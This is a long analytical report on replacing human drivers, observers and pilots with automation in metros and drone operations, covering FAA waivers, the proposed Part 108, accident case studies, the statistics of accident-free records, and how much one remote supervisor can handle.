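| Main protection against collisions | Staying close to buildings, trees or other obstructions | Radar, cameras or microphones that meet industry standards |
| Also required | ADS-B receiver and anti-collision light | ADS-B receiver and anti-collision light |
| Finds aircraft that do not broadcast | No | Yes |
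| Share of applicants | About 87% | About 13% |

Most departments therefore fly with no equipment that would detect a silent aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with the FAA's guidance for individual waivers. Under that guidance, evaluators should not recommend a waiver without an active detect-and-avoid system wherever the drone might meet another aircraft, and flying close to structures does not count as a substitute.

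The FAA probably accepts the difference because few aircraft fly below 200 feet near buildings and because the flights are useful. In the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, the former officer who started Pearland's program says that drones alone resolve about a quarter of emergency calls and reach the scene three to six minutes before officers. But medical and police helicopters also fly low near buildings, often to the same emergencies. Their crews depend on broadcasting their own position, seeing the drone's light, and the drone pilot's continuing legal duty not to endanger them.

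The FAA's description of the height limits is also unclear. One passage allows flights beyond sight up to 200 feet above the ground, or higher near an obstruction. A note below it requires electronic detection in uncontrolled airspace for any flight more than 100 feet from an obstruction. A department that wanted to cross an open field at 150 feet could read the description as requiring electronic detection or as not requiring it.

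Standard waivers also give the FAA less information. American Robotics had to send its flight records every month, while a police department only has to report incidents. The ASSURE researchers had hoped that the FAA could combine data from approved flights to justify wider permissions, which is harder if the largest group of operators sends little data.

When a public-safety agency wants one pilot to fly several drones, the FAA still reviews each case individually because manufacturers' control systems differ too much for a template, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*.

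### The proposed general rule

Part 108 would replace most waivers for flight beyond sight with a permanent rule. An advisory committee began work in 2021 and reported in March 2022. In May 2024, Congress ordered the FAA to publish a proposal within four months and a final rule within 16 months of the proposal. The FAA missed the first deadline and published its proposal on 7 August 2025, which made the final rule due on 7 December 2026. According to Ryan, the final rule had been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July. Until it appears, the FAA continues to decide applications one by one.

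The proposal covers package delivery, farming and aerial surveys, among other uses, so paid deliveries would no longer need to go through an approval process designed for airlines. Operators would have to use detect-and-avoid technology, know each drone's position and height at all times, and keep records of both. Each drone would have to broadcast its identity and position.

The plan to make some aircraft that do not broadcast their position yield to drones has caused the most difficulty. By June 2022 the FAA had granted no waivers of the current right-of-way rule, which the proposal would relax for every Part 108 operator at once. The advisory committee had recommended something similar, but the FAA told GAO that the committee had not allowed for low-flying aircraft without broadcasting equipment, or for police and military aircraft that may switch it off, and that getting these aircraft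 to give way would be a challenge. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on these provisions.

Under the proposed general rule, an operator would still need FAA approval of the area where it planned to fly, along with a permit for smaller or less risky operations or a certificate for larger ones. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met industry standards the FAA had accepted, which would largely replace individual arguments that a particular drone and sensor are safe enough.

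This would suit a company that flies one model over dozens of similar towns, and spare FAA evaluators from reading nearly the same argument dozens of times. It would also put more weight on the standards and the manufacturers' tests. A manufacturer can test the drone and sensor together, but not over every town where a customer might fly them. The operator would usually still have to notice when local traffic differs from what the manufacturer assumed.

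The FAA now has more experience than when it judged American Robotics. One of its test programs logged more than 48,000 flights beyond sight, according to the Department of Transportation. In North Texas, where several delivery companies share airspace, the FAA concluded that companies could govern many parts of a shared traffic system themselves. But those companies were working closely with the government and had agreed to follow a common standard. Operators who join once the rule is routine may be less careful.

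The final rule would determine whether removing a person requires a new FAA decision. If the rule names a role that somebody must fill, an operator who wanted to leave it empty would have to petition for an exemption, much as American Robotics did. If the rule leaves staffing to the operator, the operator could remove the person based on its own assessment, and the FAA might learn of it only during an inspection or after an accident.

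## Showing that the replacement is as safe as the person

A regulator or operator deciding whether to replace a person needs a test for what counts as safe enough and evidence that the replacement passes it. Regulators use several tests, which can give different answers about the same operation.

### Three tests of what is safe enough

For unattended trains in Britain, the Office of Rail and Road wants the digital system as a whole to achieve an outcome at least as good as one with human drivers and controllers. It expects the same of each function that equipment takes over. A line could meet the first expectation and fail the second. For example, platform doors might save more lives than the drivers' lookout did, making the line safer overall, even if cracked rails go unnoticed for longer than they did with drivers.

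To grant a waiver, the FAA must find that the flights "can safely be conducted" under the waiver's terms. This test involves no comparison, so a flight can pass even if an observer would have made it safer. The FAA's exemptions are closer to the British approach, because a petitioner can argue that the new arrangement is at least as safe as following the rule.

British law also has a test under which an employer who must do something "so far as is reasonably practicable" has to take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

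Suppose a drone inspects a pipeline across ranch land where other aircraft are rare. In this invented example, it would have one near-collision per million flight hours with observers along the route, and two with a camera system instead. The observers cost $40 per flight hour.

| Test | Can the camera replace the observers? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the person | No | The risk doubles |
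| Can safely be conducted | Probably | Two near-collisions in a million hours is a very low risk |
| Reasonably practicable | Yes | Keeping the observers would cost $40 million for each near-collision prevented |

If a second camera costing 10 cents an hour would bring the figure back down to one, each near-collision prevented would cost $100,000, and the cost-based test would probably require the operator to fit the camera. The FAA's test might not, because the flights had already passed with one camera.

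A comparison with people can also be too easy to pass. If drivers on a line can rarely stop in time for someone who falls from the platform, a driverless system that does no better would pass, though the cost-based test could still require platform doors.

The British guidance combines the two approaches. It calls for an outcome at least as good as with a driver, but calls for obstacle detection only so far as is reasonably practicable. That qualification may have come from the industry. In the Office of Rail and Road's *Responses to ORR’s January 2022 consultation on draft Goal Setting Principles*, a reviewer for RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, objected that the driver of a conventional train could not meet one draft requirement, apparently the one on obstacles. The reviewer suggested adding "where reasonably practicable", knew of no onboard system that detected obstacles other than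 by collision, and warned that lineside sensors often raised false alarms, for example over pigeons.

### A driver who has not intervened in ten years

Suppose a metro driver sits in the cab of a GoA2 train, which accelerates and brakes automatically. In ten years the driver has never had to stop the train or take over. The operator proposes to remove the driver and argues as follows.

1. A driver makes a train safer only by doing something that the equipment would not have done.
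2. This driver has done nothing of the kind in ten years.
3. The driver therefore adds no safety, and removing the driver also removes the chance of a driver's mistake.

The most obvious difficulty is that emergencies are rare. Suppose the line has 200 drivers, and each has to handle an emergency once in 50 years on average. A given driver then has about an 82 percent chance, e^(−10/50), of going a decade without one, even though the line averages four a year. The operator should therefore count interventions across the whole line, and look at other lines too if it finds none.

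The claim that the driver did nothing also depends on what the operator recorded. Logs miss many small corrections, such as holding the doors for a passenger with a walking stick. A trial of the new system alongside drivers would reveal some of them.

Deterrence is a problem for the first step, because a person can prevent harm without doing anything. Teenagers may be less likely to climb onto the back of a train if they know that staff are on board. This effect is hard to measure. An operator could run randomly chosen trains without staff and compare vandalism and trespass on those trains with the rest, but it would first have to show that the trains without staff were safe enough to run.

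None of this proves that the driver is useful. After ten years without having to intervene, the driver may be slow to react, and may open the doors on the wrong side more often than they prevent an accident. The operator can still make a good case for removing the driver by listing the emergencies in which one would matter and showing how each will be handled, but the ten-year record is a poor substitute for that list.

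### How little a clean record proves

Suppose accidents happen independently, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of having none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). The usual 95 percent limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

A record of *n* accident-free hours therefore supports only the claim that the accident rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. The same rule gave the three billion failure-free hours that the EU's strictest criterion would require of an obstacle detector. It also applies to years, trips or flights, so the idle driver's ten years, taken alone, are consistent with the driver being needed as often as once every three years and four months.

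The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) gives figures for a real train. A five-car train that runs unattended on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line had covered about 522,000 kilometers since 2013 without ever setting off in the wrong direction. The line is 10.8 kilometers long, so this is equivalent to some 48,000 end-to-end trips. The limit is therefore 3/48,000, or one wrong departure in 16,000 trips, which for this train would be about one every two years. The train set off in the wrong direction on 1 June 2019.

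Drone operators have a similar problem on a larger scale. If none of the 48,000 or so flights in the FAA's test program hit a crewed aircraft, the limit is again one in 16,000. Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Probes Amazon Drone Crashes Near Phoenix*. One collision in 16,000 flights would then mean more than 31,000 a year. Nobody expects that many, because of what engineers know about sensors and air traffic. The flight record alone could not rule it out. To show from the record that there would be no more than one collision a year, Amazon would need 1.5 billion flights without one, which would take three years at its target rate.

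Showing that a system is as safe as a person is harder still. If a line with drivers has a serious accident every ten years on average, the operator would need 30 accident-free years to show from the record that unattended running is no worse. A system exactly as safe as the drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of passing this test, and one twice as safe would have about a 22 percent chance. The test would therefore reject most systems that deserve to pass. Requiring only one accident-free year would be far too lenient, because a system five times as dangerous as the drivers would have a 61 percent chance of passing.

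Regulators can learn faster from faults that happen often. Washington's station overruns, for example, showed up within weeks. But such faults are useful evidence only about the accidents they lead to, and none came before the Yokohama train accident.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the accident rate stays constant. It did not in Yokohama, because a cable had been rubbing against a steel rail inside the train, probably since the train was built, and each trip without an accident wore away a little more of the cable's insulation.

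### Comparing unattended and staffed metros

Minor injuries might seem a better basis for comparison because they are frequent enough to count. According to Transport for London's *Rail customer safety update* (2025), the London Underground, whose trains have drivers, had 3.44 passenger injuries of any severity per million journeys in 2023/24, compared with 3.88 on main-line railways.

At the Underground's rate, an unattended line with 10 million journeys a year would have about 34 injuries. Random variation could easily move that by 12 in either direction, so an apparent improvement of a third in one year might be due to chance. Two staffed systems differ by 13 percent, so whether the line is "as safe as with a driver" also depends on which staffed system the operator chooses for comparison. Main-line journeys tend to be longer, so a rate per kilometer would probably reverse the order. Some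 of the injuries must happen on stairs and escalators, where a driver makes no difference.

Researchers have studied the economics of unattended metros more than their safety. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* used questionnaires and interviews with members of two metro benchmarking groups, and analysed data from 23 lines. It found that unattended running could cut staff numbers by 30 to 70 percent. Automated lines could run up to 42 trains an hour, and they appeared more reliable in the limited data. The study covered costs, staffing, capacity and reliability, but did not compare accident rates. Statistical analysis was left until more data are available.

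Reliability matters for safety because fewer breakdowns mean fewer passengers stuck in tunnels. But a very reliable train can still be dangerous in a rare emergency.

The way metros label their lines also makes comparisons less reliable. Community of Metros' *Unattended Train Operation* reports that some lines built for GoA4 carry attendants on every train, for example to help customers, an arrangement it calls "Attended GoA4". A study that counted these lines as unattended would credit the equipment with preventing any incidents the attendants prevented.

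Platform doors distort the comparison even more. Community of Metros' *Enhancing Platform Safety without Platform Doors* reports that metros in its two groups average about one intrusion onto the track per million journeys, and that platform doors remove that risk. Most member metros have few doors or none. Suppose a staffed line without doors and an unattended line with them each carry 100 million journeys a year. There would be about 100 intrusions on the first and almost none on the second, even if drivers had no effect. About 65 percent of intrusions are intentional, so including or excluding them would also change the result.

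A fairer comparison would be between driven and driverless lines that all have platform doors. Paris Line 1 allows this comparison on a single line, because RATP installed the doors while the trains still had drivers. An analyst could compare three periods: drivers without doors, drivers with doors, and doors without drivers. But RATP also changed the signalling and the trains, and metros often combine such improvements in one project, so even this would not completely isolate the effect of removing drivers.

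Automation can also bring hazards that are less common on staffed lines. The RSSB reviewer noted that some unattended railways had developed serious fatigue cracks in their rails because every train brakes and accelerates at the same places. Human drivers vary where they brake and accelerate, which spreads the wear.

### The train that reversed in Yokohama

The Kanazawa Seaside Line had run without crews since 1994. At 20:15 on 1 June 2019, a train with 25 passengers was due to leave Shin-Sugita station. It set off backwards, reached 25 kilometers per hour and hit the buffer at the end of the line. The crash injured 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

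The worn cable carried the command for the motors to run in the outbound direction. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, it had most likely broken about an hour earlier, while the train was already travelling outbound. The break had no effect then because the motor controllers kept the last direction they had received. The train returned to Shin-Sugita normally because the inbound command used a separate cable. When it was time to go out again, the controllers received no outbound command and stayed set to inbound.

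Several safeguards might have caught this, but each had a gap:

- The train reported its direction to the station by checking a different circuit, which was working, so the station equipment found nothing wrong.
- The function that detected backward movement worked only if the motors had received a direction command.
- The protection against running past the end of the platform took half a second to recognise its signal, by which time the train had hit the buffer.

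The dispatchers had no alarm before departure. They learned that the train had run backwards from a passenger who used the emergency call button.

The investigators would expect a crew to notice a train moving the wrong way and make an emergency stop. The train started about 24.5 meters from the buffer, and its speed on impact implies an acceleration of roughly 1 meter per second squared. If the brakes slowed it at the same rate, they had to take effect within about five seconds to stop it before the buffer. A driver who felt the train move backwards would probably have managed that, but one who was looking down at a checklist might not have.

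The missing driver was only part of the cause. The operator's older trains also ran unattended, but they would not have moved, because their motor controllers did not store the direction of travel. On ordinary trains, the motors normally receive no power unless a direction is set. The new trains combined the circuit layout of the older unattended trains with a motor controller from ordinary railways. Both had good records, but the combination was dangerous. An operator who defends a new system by citing each component's record would miss this kind of hazard.

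The design process made the problem harder to notice. The operator thought it had asked the train manufacturer to lead the integration of the trains with the rest of the railway, but the manufacturer said it could not understand every function of such specialised equipment. The function for detecting backward movement came from a general specification for ordinary railways and was meant for trains that roll back on a slope. The reviewers did not consider an unattended train driving itself in reverse, partly because it had never happened before.

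One accident is weak evidence about whether unattended trains are more dangerous on average, but it shows that the safety case should have covered the task of noticing that the train is going the wrong way.

### Delivery drone accidents

The best-documented recent drone accidents in the United States involve Amazon's MK30, which flies under the air carrier rules rather than under a waiver because it is a delivery drone.

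| Date and place | What happened | Might someone watching on site have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, Oregon | Two drones on test flights mistook rain for the ground and shut off their propellers | Probably not, once the propellers had stopped |
| October 2025, Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit the same crane | Probably |
| November 2025, Waco, Texas | A drone clipped an internet cable while taking off | Possibly |
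| February 2026, Richardson, Texas | A drone crashed into an apartment building | It depends on the cause |
| November 2026, Huntington Woods, Michigan | A drone hit a cable after a delivery and fell onto a roof | Possibly, if they could have stopped it |

Amazon's drones in Oregon were more than 200 feet up when their propellers stopped. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that a software update had made their laser sensors more prone to error in rain. Any wet-weather record Amazon had from before the update was no longer a guide to how the drones would behave.

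The collision in Arizona is the clearest example of a task that a person on site might have done better. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, described it in reports reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. On 1 October 2025 they scanned at about 06:58 and found no obstruction. Workers raised a mobile crane to about 197 feet between 07:30 and 08:00. At 09:49, a drone due to cruise at about 200 feet hit the crane. The crane operator estimated that the impact was at 150 to 165 feet.

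The crane had been standing for nearly two hours. With scans five hours apart, an obstacle that appears at a random time between them goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would cut that to 30 minutes and would have found this crane. An observer on the route would probably have seen it go up, but even an excellent risk ratio would not have covered cranes.

A second drone hit the same crane at about 09:58, according to NTSB Reports, while the crane operator was still dealing with the first strike. The first drone had taken less than two minutes to reach the crane. If the second was also flying out from the same delivery center, it probably took off several minutes after the first stopped sending data. An observer who had just watched a drone crash would presumably have told the pilot to keep the next one on the ground.

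Two crashes with one cause also violate the 3/*n* rule's assumption that accidents are independent. A fleet that shares software and maps can repeat a mistake until somebody intervenes, but one correction can fix every drone at once. Amazon said its review had found no fault in its systems, and it added visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*.

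The drone in Michigan had dropped off a bottle of shampoo when the customer realised that it was under a wire and about to rise into it, as he told Kimmins (2026) in *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*. He had no way to stop the drone, so seeing the danger did not reduce the risk. An observer would have needed a link to the pilot or a stop button, and a second or two to use it.

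Amazon has also looked for such weaknesses in tests. In February 2025 an employee deliberately flew another drone above an MK30 that was hovering over a delivery area blocked by a cart. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). A planned test like this can reveal more about a specific hazard than thousands of uneventful deliveries.

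The accident reports do not include the number of flights, so they do not give an accident rate. The count of accidents is also incomplete. FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB called the Waco collision a "non-action event" and did not investigate it, although the FAA did. A regulator who relied only on NTSB investigations would miss minor collisions with cables, which might have been a useful warning before Michigan.

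The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, has cited the crashes as an argument against the FAA's proposed Part 108, FLYING Magazine reported. The crashes are a good reason to require operators to deal with cranes and cables, but they are weaker evidence of danger to the association's members, since none of these drones hit a crewed aircraft and one company's drone may not be typical. The FAA could collect better evidence itself. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency announced the second phase of a trial program for drone flights, with modified performance measures. If the FAA counted flights, forced landings and obstacle strikes in the same way for every participant, it could at least calculate how often forced landings and strikes occur per flight.

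### When the risk moves to other people

Even a reliable average can improve while one group of passengers becomes less safe. Suppose a metro line has 50 million journeys a year, a million of them by passengers who would need help to leave a train in an emergency. With drivers, it has 50 serious injuries a year, one of them in that group. After the operator removes the drivers and installs platform doors, serious injuries fall to 40 a year, but six are in that group.

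The line is 20 percent safer on average and would easily pass a test of whether it is at least as safe as before. But the risk to passengers who need help is six times as high, while the risk to everyone else has fallen by about 30 percent.

Keeping the drivers would mean ten more people injured every year, which is a serious reason to go ahead anyway. But the passengers who need help would bear the added risk while most of the benefit goes to others, and they cannot protect themselves by being more careful. Some of them may also have no other way to travel.

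Much depends on whether the operator can reduce the risk to this group at a reasonable cost. If station staff could reach a stopped train quickly, or the trains could nearly always get to a platform, the operator might keep most of the gain without leaving anyone worse off. In response to the Office of Rail and Road's 2022 consultation, ASLEF, the British train drivers' union, asked the regulator to require step-free boarding on unattended trains, because there would be no staff on board to help. In its guidance, the regulator asks operators to consider how passengers who use wheelchairs, or who have impaired sight or hearing, will get information. Operators could also show whether such measures were working by reporting injury rates for these passengers separately.

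Removing the driver can also shift risk to other workers. A driver who is no longer on the train cannot be hurt in a collision, but somebody may have to walk through a tunnel to reach a failed train. ASLEF complained that the draft guidance did not make clear how staff would do this.

The people a drone puts at risk may not benefit from its flight. American Robotics had to keep its drones over its customers' land, but delivery drones fly over other people's homes. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* reports that the drone in Michigan fell onto the garage or shed roof of a neighbor who had not ordered the delivery. It became tangled in power lines, and the utility briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove it. Nobody was hurt.

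Delivery vans also endanger people who ordered nothing, so a drone should be compared with the van it replaces. Drones might spare several pedestrians for every person they injure in a garden. But someone sitting in a garden can do little about a drone that falls from 200 feet, while a pedestrian can look out for a van.

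## The people who remain: control rooms and remote pilots

An operator that takes staff off its trains still employs controllers, and a drone flown beyond its pilot's sight still has a pilot. Either operator might therefore argue that it has only moved a person and that the old approval should still hold, which is true for some tasks.

### Moved or removed

*D38.2 Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (2026) reports a trial by Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, in which drivers parked trains by remote control, watching the track on video. The trains ran at GoA1, so the drivers kept nearly all of their old job, including responsibility for braking, speed and the track ahead. Pictures took 150 to 200 milliseconds to reach the screen, during which a train at 30 kilometers per hour covers less than two meters. Drivers who were unfamiliar with the system found it harder to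 judge braking and drove more cautiously. A safety driver on board had to intervene for safety only once, over a lineside signal.

A controller overseeing thirty unattended trains does much less of a driver's job. The controller can calm a frightened passenger over the voice link, much as a driver could over the loudspeaker, but does not watch the track as a driver did, and so will not see a trespasser unless a detector or a passenger raises the alarm.

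An operator can apply the same test to each hazard that the old approval relied on a person to control. Someone who remains must be able to notice the hazard and act in time. The customer in Michigan whose delivery drone rose into a cable could see the danger but could not stop the drone.

### What controllers of unattended trains must be able to do

Controllers must have a two-way voice link with passengers in every carriage, including those in wheelchair spaces. The Office of Rail and Road expects the link to keep working when a train stalls or loses power, for as long as the operator's worst foreseeable incident would last.

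Controllers will find it hardest to keep up when many trains stop at once. If a power failure strands thirty driverless trains of five carriages each, passengers in 150 carriages may call the control room at the same time. With a driver on each train, the drivers could have made the announcements. A controller can broadcast one message to all the trains, but then has to find the one call about smoke among dozens asking about the delay. The operator therefore has to staff its control room for major failures as well as for normal service.

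When a passenger uses an emergency alarm, or a fire alarm goes off on a train, the controller's screen must immediately show pictures from the relevant camera. The next step depends on where the train is.

| Where the train is when a passenger uses the alarm | What the train does | What controllers do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in a platform | Stays there | Decide when to release it |
| Leaving, but still partly in the platform | Stops | Decide when to release it |
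| Between stations | Keeps running and alerts controllers | Choose the next suitable place to stop |

In the last case, controllers now decide whether to stop the train or keep it moving, as drivers used to. Stopping in a tunnel delays an ill passenger from reaching an ambulance, while keeping the train moving gives a fire more time to spread.

Some restarts also need a person's decision. The Office of Rail and Road wants an authorised person to record the suspected cause when doors repeatedly fail to close, when somebody opens a door without permission, and before a train runs past a known fire. This is in addition to the record required after a stop for an obstacle. Writing down a cause makes it harder to dismiss an alarm out of habit. Lineside detectors can react to pigeons, and a controller who has cleared fifty such alarms will be tempted to clear the next one without checking it.

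The evacuation plan has to cover every part of the line, with timings, and must be at least as effective as staff on board at keeping control and getting people out promptly. This standard is demanding because an attendant is already on the train when it stops, whereas station staff might need 15 minutes to walk to it. The operator can make up some of the difference by talking to passengers while they wait, and more by making sure a damaged train can nearly always reach a platform.

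Automation can also unintentionally make controllers' work harder. Europe's Rail's *D32.4* (2026) describes a Dutch simulation in which automatic train operation increased traffic controllers' workload because the information it produced did not match their software and procedures. The report also warns that people who mostly monitor are more exposed to boredom and fatigue, and gradually lose their skills.

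### The remote drone pilot

Under the FAA's present rules, a drone's pilot must be able to intervene even if a computer is flying the whole route. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, explain that even a fully preprogrammed flight needs a control link so that the pilot can take direct command to avoid a collision or give way.

A pilot who cannot see the drone still has to keep it within reach of the control link and within the ordinary limits on speed, height, visibility and distance from clouds. These rules are written largely for a pilot near the drone. The visibility limit, for example, requires at least 3 statute miles (4.8 kilometers) of visibility *from the control station*, so a pilot in sunny Denver could meet it while the drone flew through fog in Kansas. An applicant for a waiver would do well to offer a weather check at the drone's end,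 even though the limit does not require one.

### Supervisors and coordinators under the proposed Part 108

The FAA's proposed general rule for flight beyond visual line of sight would divide the pilot's job between two roles. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a summary by a flight-training company, an operations supervisor would be the "final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of all the operator's drones. The supervisor would also be accountable for whether staff had enough training, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). A flight coordinator would oversee the drones in the air. The FAA would not license either as a pilot and would leave the operator to make sure they were qualified.

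Commentators disagree about how closely the coordinator's role would resemble a pilot's. Pilot Institute compares it to that of a traditional pilot in command. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) points out that the proposal hardly mentions pilots, and argues that the person overseeing the drones would have very little control if the automation failed. DroneXL's view seems more accurate, because coordinators would issue high-level commands through the automated system, according to AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch* (2026). They might tell a drone to land, but could not steer it around a crane. Final authority would belong to a supervisor, who might not be watching that drone.

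A coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the specific drone model, and five hours every 12 months to stay current. That is enough time to learn the screens but not to see many emergencies. If a drone needed help once in 1,000 flight hours, a trainee who watched one drone for five hours would have about a 0.5 percent chance of seeing this. Simulated failures would teach far more than extra hours of normal flight.

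The proposal limits working time to 14 hours a day and 50 a week, with ten hours' continuous rest in every 24 hours. An operator whose safety case relies on the coordinator noticing problems would have good reason to set shorter shifts, because 14 hours is a long time to watch a screen on which almost nothing happens.

The FAA would also cap the size of some fleets. An operator with a permit could have up to 100 delivery drones or 25 survey drones, but the cap would often not apply to an operator with the fuller certificate. Separately, the manufacturer would state in its manual how many drones one coordinator could oversee. The manufacturer knows best how much help its drones need, but it has a commercial interest in a high number and cannot know how many helicopters fly over each customer's town. Operators would have to record the number and roles of their staff in a company manual, so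 there would at least be a record of any later staff cuts.

Fewer pilots does not necessarily mean fewer staff. AIN reports that an operation under a waiver might now fly a handful of drones at once, and that the number could grow to 100 or 200 under Part 108. Technicians would still need to keep each drone fit to fly.

### Why several drones need a separate waiver

An operator who wants one pilot to fly several drones beyond line of sight needs the FAA to waive both the line-of-sight rule and Section 107.35, which limits each person to one drone at a time. The two waivers deal with different problems. A sensor may replace the pilot's view of the sky around one drone, but this is no evidence that the pilot can manage a second drone while steering the first away from a helicopter.

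The limit applies to observers too. In an example from the FAA, two pilots each fly one drone and share one observer. Neither pilot exceeds the limit, but the operation needs a waiver because the observer is taking part in two flights. An observer following a drone to the west can miss an aircraft approaching another drone to the east.

When FAA evaluators review these applications, however, they mostly consider where a failed drone would land. The agency does not normally evaluate a drone's software, so it relies on keeping people out of the way. One method is to keep the drone at least as far from people horizontally as its maximum height. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at 400 feet falls for about five seconds, and at 55 miles per hour it would travel about 400 feet forward before hitting the ground. At 100 miles per hour, the fastest that Part 107 normally allows, it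 would travel more than 700 feet. The FAA therefore tells evaluators to consider a wider margin for drones that fly fast or glide.

This protects people on the ground no matter how distracted the pilot is, but it does not protect the helicopter, whose safety depends on what the operator proved when it applied to fly beyond sight.

### How many vehicles one person can watch

In earlier simulations, pilots who controlled several drones generally had a heavier workload and a poorer grasp of the situation, largely because they kept switching between sources of information. More recent work has focused on drones that need much less attention.

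Adams, Sanchez and colleagues tested six certified pilots from the delivery company Wing on its own simulator (*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, 2024). Each pilot supervised about 30 drones in one hour-long session and an average of about 76 in another. In each session the pilots dealt with one nearby crewed aircraft, then with two, and finally with bad weather. The researchers used eye trackers, heart monitors and other sensors to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload.

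The larger fleet made no significant difference to overall workload, which generally stayed in the normal range. The pilots' situational awareness also measured good to very good. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse.

That claim is too strong for a test of six people, all of whom had the larger fleet in their second session, after they had practised. Wing supplied the pilots and the software. The crewed aircraft were not supposed to make the pilots pause operations, so the test hardly covered the moments when a person has to step in. The weather did require a pause, but the pilots knew roughly when the next weather report would arrive. Even so, a few had not paused the system when the researchers questioned them, about two to six minutes after the change.

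The team also used a model to predict how workload would grow with the number of drones, *n*:

workload = *a* × (1 + 0.5 ln *n*)

Here *a* is the workload of watching one drone. The logarithm reflects the idea that people scan a crowded screen more efficiently than by inspecting each item in turn. Increasing the fleet 2.6-fold, from 29 drones to 76, raises the predicted workload by only 18 percent. The model still predicted overload with both fleets, but the sensors did not detect it.

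Other tests have found lower limits. In *Overloaded, Underloaded, or in Control*, 24 people each watched between three and nine simulated self-driving cars in streets modelled on Coventry, England. Their only task was to identify cars that might need help and pass them to another operator. IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* apparently covers the same study, and quotes the research centre's director as saying that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. Adams told DroneDJ that in field trials of drone swarms for the US military, a single commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time, though the commander completed the missions.

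These figures are compatible because the tasks differ. A suburban street presents more doubtful situations per minute than the sky over Dallas, and Wing's drones resolved most of theirs without human help. The number of vehicles one person can supervise therefore doesn't carry over from one system to another. Short experiments also cannot measure boredom. The pilots in *FleetScape* (2026), a test of a control display for fleets of five, 10 and 15 drones, had seven minutes to cover as much ground as possible, so their results don't show how alert pilots would be in the sixth hour of a quiet shift.

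Watching may grow slowly with the size of the fleet, but clashes between emergencies do not. Naumann and Adam (2025) describe a remote operator who monitors several automated trains and, when one malfunctions, drives it by hand, mostly for 10 to 20 minutes. Suppose the operator has 20 trains running 7,300 hours a year, and each needs this help once in 200 hours. These figures are invented, but they show how the numbers behave:

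- The operator takes over a train 20 × 7,300 / 200 = 730 times a year.
- While the operator drives for 15 minutes, the chance that one of the other 19 trains also needs help is about 19 × 0.25 / 200, or 2.4 percent.
- Two trains therefore need the same operator at once about 17 times a year.

With 40 trains, takeovers would overlap about 71 times a year. Doubling the fleet quadruples the overlaps, because there are twice as many takeovers and each is twice as likely to coincide with another. If one cause disables many trains at once, this calculation greatly underestimates the number of overlaps.

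An operator can reduce clashes by adding staff or ensuring that trains can wait safely. A stationary train can usually wait safely, but a drone with a failing battery cannot. It therefore makes sense that the Washington commission decided to examine a plan for one controller to do the work of two, even on a railway where every train has a driver.

### Taking over by hand in Kuala Lumpur

The Kelana Jaya line in Kuala Lumpur has run without drivers since the late 1990s. On 24 May 2021, after a fault, a staff member was manually driving an empty train when it collided in a tunnel with a train carrying 213 passengers. By the first official count, 47 people were seriously injured and well over 100 more were slightly hurt. Malaysia's transport ministry blamed the collision on the driver's negligence in taking the empty train in the wrong direction.

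Two years earlier, in Yokohama, a train running automatically, with no staff on board to stop it, had also set off the wrong way. In Kuala Lumpur, the accident happened under manual driving. The automatic system kept trains apart while it was driving them, but once a person took over, safety depended on that person choosing the right direction and on someone in the control centre noticing a mistake.

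One person's carelessness is therefore not enough to explain the crash. Staff on an unattended line seldom drive, and when they do, something has usually already gone wrong. If a line with 100 qualified staff needs manual recovery 50 times a year, each of them will do it about once every two years, which is less practice than a driver on a conventional line gets in a morning.

The Office of Rail and Road's guidance limits the speed of a train that staff recover by hand, and expects its driver to have a clear view ahead. These are sensible precautions against hitting something stationary, but they do not protect against an automatic train coming the other way, since the driver can stop only one of the two. Controllers would also have to keep other trains out of that section until somebody had confirmed the direction of travel, ideally from an instrument as well as the driver's report.

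Attendants could face a similar problem. Naumann and Adam describe staff who mainly serve passengers but drive the train from a tablet when the automation fails. They may be in the middle of another task when this happens, and have to work out where the train is and why it stopped before moving it.

### When the link fails

The mobile network usually worked well in the remote parking trial, but remote driving became impossible when a music festival with 17,500 visitors next to the test site crowded the network. Europe's Rail takes this as a reason to reserve bandwidth for remote driving. A control room that relied on the same network for a whole fleet would have lost remote control of every train in the area at once. A calculation that assumes independent faults does not account for this kind of shared failure.

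A remote pilot who loses the link to a drone cannot control it, however alert they are, so the drone follows a response chosen before takeoff, often flying back to where it started. The FAA warns that if the pilot is working from a moving vehicle, the returning drone might fly over people and endanger other aircraft. The programmed response has to be safe without a pilot until the link returns.

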